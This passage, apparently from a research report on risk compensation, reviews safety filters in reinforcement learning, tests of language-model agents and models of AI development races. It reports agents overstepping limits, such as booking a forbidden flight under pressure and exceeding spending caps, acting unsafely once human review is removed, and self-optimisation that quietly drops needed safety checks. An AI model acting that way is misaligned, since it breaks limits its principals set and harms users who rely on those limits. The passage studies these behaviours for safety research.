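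This filter blocked proposed moves rather than rewriting them, so the agent never tried a blocked move and never learned that it was bad. This is the lack of evidence described in the last column of the stairwell table. A penalty of 100 points for every blocked move was meant to supply that evidence, but it closed only 25 to 45% of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early. It fell on a turn that might lead to a crash several moves later, and that danger is harder to learn than a crash itself. The penalty also exaggerated small risks. Under the strict filter, which blocked moves with more than a 1% chance of collision, a move with a 2% chance carried the same penalty as losing the game.

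The filter seems to have changed the agents' playing style as well. All three that trained behind it concentrated on cutting off the other snake instead of collecting apples at a safe distance. This strategy was sensible while the filter protected them from collisions, but poor without it.

Könighofer and colleagues concluded that the filter has to stay on after training. Carr, Junges and colleagues were more hopeful in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), published the same year. They trained agents that could see only part of their surroundings, and found that the agents remained safe after an initial period behind a shield. They recommend phasing the shield out slowly, so that the agent learns to imitate it. This probably helps because the agent meets a few of the bad outcomes while the shield still prevents most of them. The method therefore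 suits a shield that is stricter than necessary, the case Carr and colleagues had in mind, but not a setting where a single failure would be catastrophic.

### What a learner can achieve if the filter stays

Many engineers suspected that filters also made learners worse at their tasks. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that an ideal filter does not. Let *A*(*s*) be the set of actions in state *s* after which the machine can still avoid failure for ever. They call a filter φ *perfect* if

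φ(*s*, *a*) is in *A*(*s*) for every proposal *a*, and φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* is already in *A*(*s*).

A perfect filter blocks every dangerous action and leaves all others unchanged. If training starts in a safe state, the machine never fails during training, whatever actions the learner proposes. A learning method that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one. If a policy's reward is within a small amount ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy with the same filter attached has a reward within ε of the best safe policy's.

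The best policy in the filtered environment earns as much reward as the best safe policy does without the filter. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter does not change them, and the policy earns just as much in the filtered environment. The best filtered policy must therefore be at least as good. It cannot be better, because all its actions are safe after correction, and no safe policy beats the best one.

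Aliasing does not contradict this guarantee, which covers the policy and filter together. At the stairwell, a robot that always proposes a rush still earns the maximum of 10 as long as the filter stays. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that the policy does not inherit the guarantee when it runs alone. The learner that got stuck in Markgraf's demonstration does not contradict the theorem either, because the theorem guarantees convergence only for methods that converge anyway.

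Real filters are rarely perfect. A filter that is too lenient lets some failures through, and one that is too strict can reduce reward, as happened to a more cautious Snake agent whose filter kept it from apples that carried even a slight risk. Oh and colleagues tested a filter that simulated the consequences of each action and another that needed less computation because it relied on a neural network's estimate of danger. With a simulated car on two driving tasks, the first filter allowed no safety violations in five training runs per task. The second allowed some, but fewer than standard methods without a filter. The filtered learners' final scores matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered learners, perhaps because the filtered car spent less time trying actions that led to crashes.

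### Learners that adapt to their filter

Experiments with simulated robots have shown that training behind a safety filter can be an advantage if the filter stays in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes matches in which four-legged robots raced each other to a touchdown line. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Robots that had trained with a filter and kept it won 76.5% of their matches and had no safety violations in 90%. Wu and colleagues also added the same filter to robots trained with four other methods, but only after training. The share of matches without a violation rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by no more than 7.4 points and stayed far below 76.5%.

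Adding the filter after training hurt performance more in a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended. Three of the four types of robot won less often with the filter added, by 10 to 22 percentage points. These robots kept proposing moves that the filter had to correct, and they lost ground with each correction. Robots trained with the filter had learned to "cooperate with the filter", as Wu and colleagues put it, by choosing tactics that rarely triggered it.

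This is compatible with action aliasing, which gives a learner no reason to avoid corrections, because the two cases differ in how a correction affects the reward. The parcel robot gets its full 10 points after a correction, whereas a racing robot that runs into the filter's limits may lose the match. The racing robot's ordinary reward then works like a penalty for unsafe proposals, and nobody has to choose the size of that penalty. This happens only when the filter's substitute action is worse for the task than a good safe proposal would have been.

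Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, applied the same approach to a humanoid robot that had to keep every part of its body away from a person. In simulation, the robot met the safety requirement 99.95% of the time while earning 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. When no safe action is left, which would never happen with a perfect filter, their filter chooses the action with the least predicted harm. After a hard push, for example, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the person. Because the filter is a neural network trained on experience, there is no proof that it will work in new situations.

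### Building the filter into the policy

A safety filter cannot always be kept after training. When several robots share a space, a joint filter needs the position and proposed action of every robot, and its workload grows with the square of their number. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, therefore trained robots behind a joint filter and then removed it. Three simulated robots, each starting opposite its goal, had to cross an arena with four obstacles. Soft actor-critic, a standard learner that credits rewards to the actions it proposes, had no collisions in training. Without the filter, it collided in 98.3% of test episodes. It also reached every goal, so measuring only task success would have missed the problem.

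Gadipudi and colleagues replaced the standard learner with implicit Q-learning, which learns only from executed actions and does not need to estimate the value of untried ones. They also *distilled* the filter into the policy. To do this, they generated artificial situations in which robots were about to collide, found what the filter would do in each, and trained the policy to do the same, so no robot had to come near a collision. The table shows the effect of each change after the filter was removed.

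| Training behind the filter | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Standard learner and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

The first two rows suggest that most of the collisions among three robots happened because the learner credited the wrong action. Learning from executed actions did not help in a crowd of 16, because the filter had kept the robots out of such tight situations during training. Distillation made up for this missing experience, but it also made the robots more hesitant, and some waited at a narrow passage instead of reaching their goal. The comparison has no row for a standard learner trained without a filter, so the filter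 may not have caused all of the 98.3%.

Across several settings, the distilled policies that sensed only their immediate surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, though the true rate could still be as high as roughly one in 600. Robots trained with a rival method that used penalties instead of distillation collided in up to 44% of episodes under the same conditions, and they reached few of their goals when there were four obstacles and three robots.

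Gadipudi and colleagues also proved a limit on how far imitation errors can take a robot into the safety margin. If the robot's policy breaks the filter's speed limit by at most ν metres per second, then *h*, the distance to the safety margin, never falls below −ν/α. If the margin is ρ metres wide, the robot cannot hit the obstacle as long as ν is less than αρ. With α = 2 and a margin of 10 centimetres, for example, it can exceed the limit by any amount less than 0.2 metres per second indefinitely, because the errors do not add up over time. The proof applies to robots that can change speed instantly. For robots that need time to accelerate, the margin may be too thin for the proof to rule out a collision, so the evidence is experimental.

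Policies trained with three robots had no collisions in groups of up to eight. In random layouts, collisions occurred in less than 1% of episodes with 16 robots and in 3.3% with 20. In a harder layout, where all the robots cross at the centre, collisions began with more than 12 robots. The researchers also flew up to five small drones at a time without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, all the drones reached their goals without touching anything.

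### Whether to keep, remove or distil the filter

Keeping the filter on after training is the best default. The proof by Oh and colleagues applies only if the filter stays on, and the Snake agents and racing robots did well with one. It makes sense to train the machine with the same filter it will use afterward, since adding one later can reduce performance. A penalty for corrections is still worth trying. It made little difference to the Snake agents while the filter was on, but gave them some protection when it was off.

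Removing a filter after ordinary training is hard to justify. Where failures would do little harm, engineers can phase the filter out, as Carr and colleagues did, and observe how the policy behaves without it. Where failures would do serious harm, they can run that test in a simulator first. They should check how often the policy proposes unsafe actions, because the filter will make the executed actions look safe whether or not the policy is.

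Distillation suits machines that cannot run the filter once deployed. For 20 robots, the joint filter took 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, while each distilled policy took 0.6 milliseconds. However, distillation gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how well the artificial situations match the real ones. A team that expects 20 robots should therefore not rely on tests with three. If there is enough computing time to run the filter, engineers can distill it and also leave it on, so that the filter and the distilled policy each cover some of the other's mistakes.

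### How far this resembles risk compensation

Much like Peltzman's drivers, the Snake agents adopted a bold strategy when protection made it worthwhile. When the safeguard was removed, they lacked the old caution, as the Haifa parents had. Drivers with better brakes and robots behind a filter both learn from experience, and the safeguard prevents some of the experiences they would learn from.

But the parcel robot gains nothing by rushing. Peltzman's driver gives up safety to arrive sooner, while action aliasing makes a learner careless even when carelessness brings no more reward than care. Restrained behavior is therefore a poor guide to what such a learner will propose. People also know that stairs are dangerous without falling down them, and even those who learn mainly from losses usually suffer a few. A learner behind a perfect filter suffers none, and unlike a language model, it cannot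 be warned in words.

A good filter keeps the executed actions safe whatever the learner proposes, so the offset share is zero for every harm that the filter covers. This changes if the filter is less reliable in use than it was in training. Suppose that a parcel robot trained without a filter would still rush by mistake on 2% of its trips. Engineers add a filter that catches 95% of rushes, and expect a fall on 0.1% of trips. But if they trained the robot in a simulator behind a flawless version of the filter, it may propose a rush on half of its trips. It will then fall on 2.5% of them, compared with 2% if it had trained and worked without a filter. In the earlier formula, *e* is 95%, exposure has risen 25-fold, and the offset share is about 1.26.

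If the filter had let through the same 5% of rushes during training, the robot would have learned to creep, because rushing would have earned an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, less than creeping. Engineers can let the filter fail like this on purpose in a simulator, where a fall does no damage.

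## Giving language-model agents safeguards they know about

The parcel robot could learn about its filter only through rewards, but an agent built on a language model can read about a safeguard before it acts. A language model is a program trained to continue text, and developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as email, files and payment systems.

If a language-model agent acts more boldly after reading about a safeguard, it may be imitating the people whose writing it learned from, who often relax when they feel safe. It may instead be responding to incentives, having worked out that the safeguard makes a risk less harmful. Or its training may have rewarded bold behaviour in similar situations. Imitation should vary with the wording or language of the prompt even when the payoffs stay the same, whereas a response to incentives should change with the payoffs. A trained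 habit may continue after the conditions that rewarded it have changed.

### Asking models about a new safety rule

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including risk compensation. Each risk compensation test described a manager with a risky option and the personal risk attached to it, and asked how likely the model would be to go ahead, from 0% to 100%. A second version added that the organisation had introduced a regulation reducing the risk. Five tests in each of 200 management scenarios gave 1,000 pairs of answers per model.

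The score for each pair was the change in the answer divided by the larger of the two answers. A model that moved from 50% to 70% would score 20/70, or 0.29. OpenAI's GPT-4o also averaged 0.29. Risk compensation was one of the weaker biases, ranking 22nd of 30 by average score across the models.

Calling this a bias is questionable, since the rational driver in Peltzman's model also takes more risk when the expected harm from it falls. The added statement also did not specify the size of the reduction, so nobody can calculate an offset share from the answers. Imitation and a response to incentives would produce the same result.

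Models' answers to questions also poorly predict what they do as agents. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), models recognized that an action was dangerous in more than 98% of tests, but as agents they avoided such actions in fewer than 26% of tests.

### Tests in which agents act

An experiment in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) comes closest to testing risk compensation in newer agents. Agents received incomplete information from a tool and could either act on it or check with the user first. The researchers repeated some of the tests with 13 agents, replacing an irreversible action with a reversible one. When the action was reversible, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often in one test, and three acted 29 to 38 points more often in another. The safeguard made some agents more willing to act without checking, although only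 a minority in each test showed increases this large, and acting on less evidence can be sensible when a mistake is easy to correct.

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) took records of agents at work, cut each one off at a risky point and had models choose the next action. In some versions, they removed a safeguard, the chance for someone to review the action before it took effect. Across nine models, 45 of the 86 choices that had been safe became unsafe without that review. The share ranged from two of ten for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to eight of nine for Qwen3 32B. Agents that compensate for risk should have become more careful.

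Counting only choices that started out safe exaggerates the effect, because they can change in only one direction. But increasing the number of people affected turned only 14 of 78 safe choices unsafe, so ordinary variation probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The wording may explain more of it. In one case, an agent had to decide whether to send customers' names and phone numbers to a marketing agency. In the version without oversight, the user also approved the transfer in advance and described the file as standard marketing information. All nine models sent it. They may have been responding to the permission, so a test of risk compensation would have to remove the oversight without also adding permission.

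### Paying to protect a teammate

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested incentives more directly. In its dialogue game, each of two agents must choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by paying a fee and giving up a reward for its own work. It can then post an anonymous warning.

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant had a scripted partner that always did its part. A check then earned the pair 1 point in total and cost the agent 0.35 points in lost reward plus a fee *k*. If the agent received a share α of the pair's point, checking paid off for it only when

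α > 0.35 + *k*.

With a fee of 0.10, for example, an agent that got 40% of the benefit would lose by checking, although the pair would gain 0.55 points. Each model made 3,015 decisions at various shares and fees. The table shows how often three of the models checked when checking would lose the agent 0.05 points, break even or gain it 0.05 points.

| Model | Loses 0.05 | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 |
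|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

This is moral hazard, since the agents take less care when someone else gets more of the benefit. It is not risk compensation, because nobody added a safeguard. But agents that follow their payoffs this closely would probably check less if a safeguard reduced their share of a loss.

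Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, checked in 98% of the decisions where checking lowered its own payoff, even though it understood the payoffs perfectly. In its written reasons, it sometimes gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. Yet when both agents could choose freely, Fable 5 checked in 56% of cases with no fee, 6% with a fee of 0.15 and none with a fee of 0.40, possibly because the pair earned its team reward only if both agents ended up choosing correctly, and Fable 5 could no longer rely on its partner. A model that looks unselfish in one version of a game may therefore check much less often in another.

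Malenfant also showed how optimisation can reduce checking. He had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 repeatedly rewrite its own instructions to raise its score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while checking fell from 51% of decisions to 0.3%. In this game, the unsafe option always looked the most valuable, so an agent following the new instructions could identify it without checking. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it. Anyone who tracked only the team's success would have missed the loss of a precaution that was still needed.

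Every payoff in the game is a number of points, so the incentives are unusually clear. An agent handling someone's email has no such figures and may rely on habits from training or from human text.

### Safety instructions in 16 languages

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports a case in which safety instructions seemed to backfire, which he compares to risk homeostasis. He ran 1,584 simulations in which ten agents lived in a facility under an increasingly coercive authority figure. Some agents had instructions to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui measured the group's condition with an index that rose with sexual content and private monologue and fell with protective speech.

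In the first 150 simulations, giving the instructions to all ten agents instead of none lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. The instructions had the expected effect in eight of 16 languages, and no effect or a harmful one in the other eight. When Fukui tested three families of models, the instructions helped in English in all three, but whether they backfired in Japanese depended on the model.

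The comparison with risk homeostasis is weak. The instructions told agents how to behave without making harmful behaviour less dangerous, so the agents had no added safety to offset by taking more risks. Fukui's analysis of the agents' remarks points towards imitation. About 89% of protective remarks in Japanese were appeals to group harmony, with or without the instructions, compared with 41% in English. English-speaking agents more often defended a particular person. The models may well have picked up these habits from their training text.

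It is also unclear whether the Japanese groups got worse. When the authority figure imposed silence, agents with the instructions refused 74% of the time, compared with 52% without them. The index counts private monologue as a bad sign, but much of the monologue came when sexual themes first appeared and could reflect discomfort. The index also relies on keywords, which miss indirect speech. The instructions were in English even when the agents spoke Japanese, which could also have affected the result.

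Other tests suggest that safeguards usually don't backfire. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that explicit safety warnings reduced unsafe actions in most models, though unevenly. For *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers examined 300 runs of a coding agent with added guardrails. The guardrails prevented abnormal actions in 129 runs and introduced new ones in seven. Developers should still test safety instructions in every language their agents will use.

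### Taking risks together

Agents also influence each other's risk-taking. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 800 Llama-3.3-70B agents with 764 people. Each player chose among nine places to look for food. Farther places offered larger rewards but a higher chance of attack by a predator. Players chose first alone and then in pairs, where the midpoint of the pair's choices decided the outcome for both.

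In both populations, the bolder partner became more cautious and the more cautious partner became bolder. The bolder partner changed more among people, while the more cautious partner changed more among agents. People also responded to their partner's latest move, whereas the agents showed no detectable response to it.

No agent in this experiment received a safeguard, so it shows social influence, not risk compensation. It does suggest that a safeguard that emboldens one agent could indirectly embolden its partner. However, the researchers had instructed the agents to be cautious, neutral or risk-seeking. A separate group without such instructions became slightly more cautious in pairs, moving from an average position of 4.26 alone to 4.01. The results come from a single model playing for points and may not apply to other models.

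### Dropping rules under pressure

An agent can also take more risks because its task has become harder. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents goals that conflicted with their safety rules. One had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane, but found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. It booked a flight as an "exception". When the request was not urgent, an agent in the same situation refused and explained why.

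Under high pressure, GPT-4o's average compliance with the rules fell from 71% to 55%, while its success at the task rose from 61% to 69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance fell from 69% to 47%, and its success fell from 66% to 59%. Repeating the rules prominently or asking GPT-4o to review its plan first did not prevent its decline in compliance. Keeping signs of urgency away from the part of the agent that made the plan helped Gemini considerably but GPT-4o only a little.

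In Peltzman's terms, pressure makes driving fast more valuable, whereas a safeguard makes it less dangerous. These agents therefore show a conflict between goals, not risk compensation. Jiang and Tang call their results a lower bound on the danger in real deployments, but that is far from certain. A model that treats a test scenario as fictional might be more careful with a real customer's money, or less careful if a real customer kept pleading.

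Newer models have the same weakness to some degree. In the simulated economies of *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), models broke safety rules in 10% to 30% of cases when nobody had asked them to, with GPT-5.4 at 11%. Every model refused a direct request to exceed a spending or risk cap, yet several exceeded the cap when given a target return and no such request. A developer who tests only whether an agent refuses bad requests would miss these violations.

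### The argument about cheap rollback

The people who configure an agent may respond to a safeguard even if the agent does not. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue this about *rollback*, the automatic reversal of an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent applies for a flat on someone's behalf. If the system can release the money it set aside and retry a failed application in the background, most mistakes do little harm. Requests to confirm each step annoy users, and users who see too many start approving them without reading. Developers therefore have a reason to let the agent guess more often instead of asking.

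Rollback can lower the confidence an agent needs to act without asking the user. Suppose that asking causes 1 unit of trouble and a mistake causes 20. An agent that is right with probability *p* should act without asking when 20(1 − *p*) is less than 1, so it needs to be more than 95% confident. If rollback reduces the trouble from a mistake to 4 units, the agent needs to be only more than 75% confident. The table shows the result for 100 proposed actions if the agent's confidence is accurate and asking always prevents a mistake.

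| Agent's confidence, spread evenly | Rollback | Actions without asking | Expected mistakes | Total loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 100% | No | 10 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 50% to 100% | Yes | 50 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 90% to 100% | No | 50 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 90% to 100% | Yes | 100 | 5 | 20 |

Rollback makes the less certain agent's loss five times as large, with an offset share of 6. It reduces the more certain agent's loss by a fifth, with an offset share of 0.75. The results differ because the less certain agent had been holding back more, asking about nearly everything. The user may still prefer rollback in both cases, since it saves 40 or 50 interruptions. But if the developer bears only half of the loss from a mistake, the most profitable threshold falls to 50%, and users bear much of the loss from the extra guessing.

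Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis and say nobody has measured it in working systems. The experiment with reversible actions supports it only indirectly, because it measured agents' choices and not developers' settings. Rollback may also be too rare to have had much effect yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

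Developers may also overestimate what rollback can do. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Somebody must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent must have permission to restore it, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. In the paper's experiments, restoring an old copy of a file also erased edits that a colleague had made since. Its draft classification of 536 tools that agents use puts 115 of the 203 that change anything in the least reversible class. A reviewer agreed with only about half of the ratings he checked, and where he disagreed, he usually thought the action was harder to undo.

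### Keeping a record of every rollback

Bhatia and Neuman still want rollback, but propose that each rollback permanently lower the reputation of the agent that caused it, even if the reversal worked perfectly. Other systems could then trust that agent less. They compare this to aviation safety programmes, which record near misses. Such a record would again penalise careless guessing and would preserve information that is otherwise lost when recovery goes smoothly.

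However, a developer who loses reputation with every rollback has a reason to leave small mistakes uncorrected or to fix them outside the official system. Penalising the original error, whether or not anyone reverses it, would avoid this, but someone would have to detect the error first. If the penalty is small, developers may also feel free to guess as long as they accept it, much as the Haifa parents treated their fine as a price for arriving late.

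Another difficulty is that a simple count of cancellations could penalise the wrong agent. In the flat example, the letting agency's agent might demand excessive personal data and force the user's agent to cancel. Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that legal responsibility is unsettled when several organisations share a task. A raw count would also penalise agents that do more work or harder work, so the record should give a rate for comparable tasks. A permanent mark may be of little use to users after the agent's developer has replaced the underlying model.

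A record can also help the agent. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent that abandons a failed approach returns to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong, which it can use on its next attempt. But the note imposes no penalty on the developer, so it does not remove the developer's incentive to let the agent guess.

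## Making AI development safer when developers compete

A developer may let its agents guess more often because it worries about rivals whose agents ask fewer questions. Competition matters even more when companies race to build the most powerful models. The first to succeed can expect a large commercial advantage, but an accident could hurt everyone, so each company bears only part of the risk it creates by moving fast.

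The single AI company in the earlier model weighed extra capability against its own survival. When there are rivals, a company that delays also loses its place in the market, and its delay improves safety less because the other companies keep developing AI.

Researchers have modelled this problem for about a decade. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) how the value of winning the race can weaken a developer's reasons to be careful. In their model, each developer makes a single decision. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models a race over time, in which a competitor who waits can learn more before using the risky technology. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied safety subsidies and the price of computing power.

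Guest and colleagues (2023) called the risk of compensation in AI the "dangerous valley" problem. A developer with no way to control a powerful model might not dare to release it, and one with perfect control could release it safely. Partial control may make a developer confident enough to release a model that is still dangerous. For example, training with human feedback makes models more reliable, which may have encouraged some companies to release more capable ones. Safety work could therefore backfire, but the argument doesn't establish how much of the safety gain riskier releases would cancel.

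### Gan's model of the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the problem numerically over a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning it.

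Gan measures danger by the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). A 75% probability corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

Slower development gives safety research longer to accumulate before each new model arrives. Let *V* be the amount by which *H* falls if all the developers take one month longer. Competing developers settle at the speed where

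*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of developers and *r* is the fraction of value that a developer loses by waiting a month. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Gan uses three developers, an *r* of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half. With that κ, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

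A developer that alone delays by a month loses 0.25% of its value by waiting and another 2.5% through its lower chance of the prize, or 2.75% altogether. But its delay removes only a third as much danger as a delay by all three developers, so it will accept the delay only if *V* is at least 3 × 2.75%, or 8.25%. When the probability of catastrophe is near 75%, a fall in *H* of that size lowers that probability by about two percentage points.

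The 8.25% is the sum of 0.25, 0.50 and 7.5. The 0.25 is the ordinary loss from waiting, the 0.50 arises because a developer ignores the protection that its delay gives the other two, and the 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. A *common rule*, which binds every developer to the same speed, removes the last two parts. One of them still wins the prize, and waiting doesn't lower any developer's chance of winning it, so further delay is worthwhile for the group as long as it cuts *H* by more than 0.25% a month.

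| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers compete | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in the third row is close to a halt, and it is best only for the developers themselves, because Gan leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The last row is probably a better guide to what a government worried about foreign rivals might accept.

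### How much of a safety gain survives the race

Suppose safety research becomes 25% more productive. If developers kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. In Gan's model they speed up, and the probability falls only to 66%. Speeding up therefore offsets about a quarter of the safety gain, which is close to the estimates for NASCAR drivers.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to the baseline | Risk at the old speed | Risk after developers respond | Computing power spent on capability | Offset share |
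|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 61% | 0.26 |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 78% | 0.34 |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% | 95% | 0.29 |

The developers speed up because better research reduces the benefit of further delay. Each month of research removes a larger fraction of the danger ahead, but less danger remains to remove. At the old speed, another month of delay now cuts *H* by slightly less than 8.25%, so the delay is no longer worthwhile. In the last row, the developers reach the limit of 95%, since the other 5% goes to safety research. They cannot speed up further, which helps to explain why the offset share stops rising.

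Developers respond in the opposite way when safety research starts out weaker. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, no amount of delay meets the 8.25% condition, so they race at the 95% limit and the risk is 89%. Raising productivity to the baseline would cut the risk to 81% if they kept racing at that speed. But it also makes waiting worthwhile, so they slow down to 50% and the risk falls to 75%, which makes the offset share negative.

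These figures may flatter safety work, because Gan fixes the share that developers spend on it and so leaves no room for crowding out.

### The White House accord and two alternatives

On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that its internal controls work, bring in an outside auditor and let an independent board committee oversee the results.

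The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Gan argues that a binding accord would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much by speeding up.

Audits could still reduce risk by making developers work harder on safety. Suppose, generously, that every developer raises its safety share from 5% to 25%. The risk then falls to 54%, while capability research rises from 50% of computing power to 75%, the most that the larger safety share allows. Interpolating between Gan's other results suggests that the risk would have been about 46% if capability research had stayed at 50%. By speeding up, developers therefore cancel roughly a quarter of the risk reduction from the extra safety work, much as they do when research becomes more productive.

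| Measure | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One developer slows to the pace of the common rule | 57% |
| Every developer spends 25% on safety | 54% |
| Common rule on speed | 6% |
| Common rule on speed, and every developer spends 25% on safety | 4% |

A developer that slows alone to the pace of the common rule delivers 27% of the reduction that the rule would bring. Gan stresses how little this is, but it is nearly a proportionate share for one developer out of three. The developer's rivals even slow down a little, from 50% to 35%, probably because they have one fewer serious competitor.

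A bigger obstacle is how much the restrained developer loses. It finishes in 69 months while its rivals finish in about 20, so its chance of winning the prize drops from one third to about 1%. A company that answers to shareholders is unlikely to accept that for long. If all three developers pledged to slow down, each would gain by breaking the pledge, because at that pace another month of delay cuts *H* by only 0.25%.

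In theory, open publication would also remove the incentive to race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep much of their work private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings too.

### Where the numbers come from

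Several of Gan's inputs, including the 18-month takeoff, the 75% probability of catastrophe and the 40% probability under a strict safety regime, are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and forecasts about AI. Gan assumed that developers spend half their computing power on capability and chose κ so that competition would produce that figure. The 7.5% for the contest is therefore what the other two parts leave unexplained, and no one has measured it in a real market.

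When the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, competing developers require a monthly fall in *H* of only 1.7%, and the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest also accounts for less of the gap. Removing the contest before the other cause closes 69% of the gap, compared with 91% when the risk is 75%. Averaged over both orders of removal, removing the contest closes 44% of the gap, compared with 65%.

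The calibration fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because no value of κ then makes developers settle at 50%. When the risk is that low, impatience and indifference to rivals' losses are enough to push developers past 50%. Gan mentions that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, which is below the 12% limit. But those estimates don't assume a rapid takeoff, so they are not directly comparable with his.

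### When developers can react to each other

Gan's developers choose one speed and keep to it, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can each choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time in response to each other. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a constant rate *g*. While the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

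The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means staying level with the threshold. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and the hazard is the same however far the leader is above the threshold. The results are then as follows:

| Rate of safety progress (*g*) | Only racing is stable | Both racing and pacing are stable | Only pacing is stable |
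|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Hazard below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| 0.9 | Hazard below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

If the hazard is 0.4, the firms race when *g*, the rate of safety progress, is 0.5 and pace themselves when it is 0.9. Faster safety progress helps because a firm that stays level with the threshold can then advance almost as fast as one that races, so it loses little by being careful. In Gan's baseline, by contrast, more productive safety research leads developers to speed up.

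But the same table also shows that a safeguard can backfire severely. Suppose that *g* is 0.5 and the hazard is 1.2, so the firms pace themselves and face no risk. If a new safeguard makes running ahead less dangerous and cuts the hazard to 0.4, the firms race, stay above the threshold permanently and will eventually have a disaster. Safety work therefore encourages firms to pace themselves when it raises the level at which AI is safe, but encourages them to race when it only reduces the danger beyond that level.

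In the middle column, as in the collective-risk dilemma, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress for six months while *g* is 0.5, it can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms would benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal models.

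### A ceiling on monthly risk

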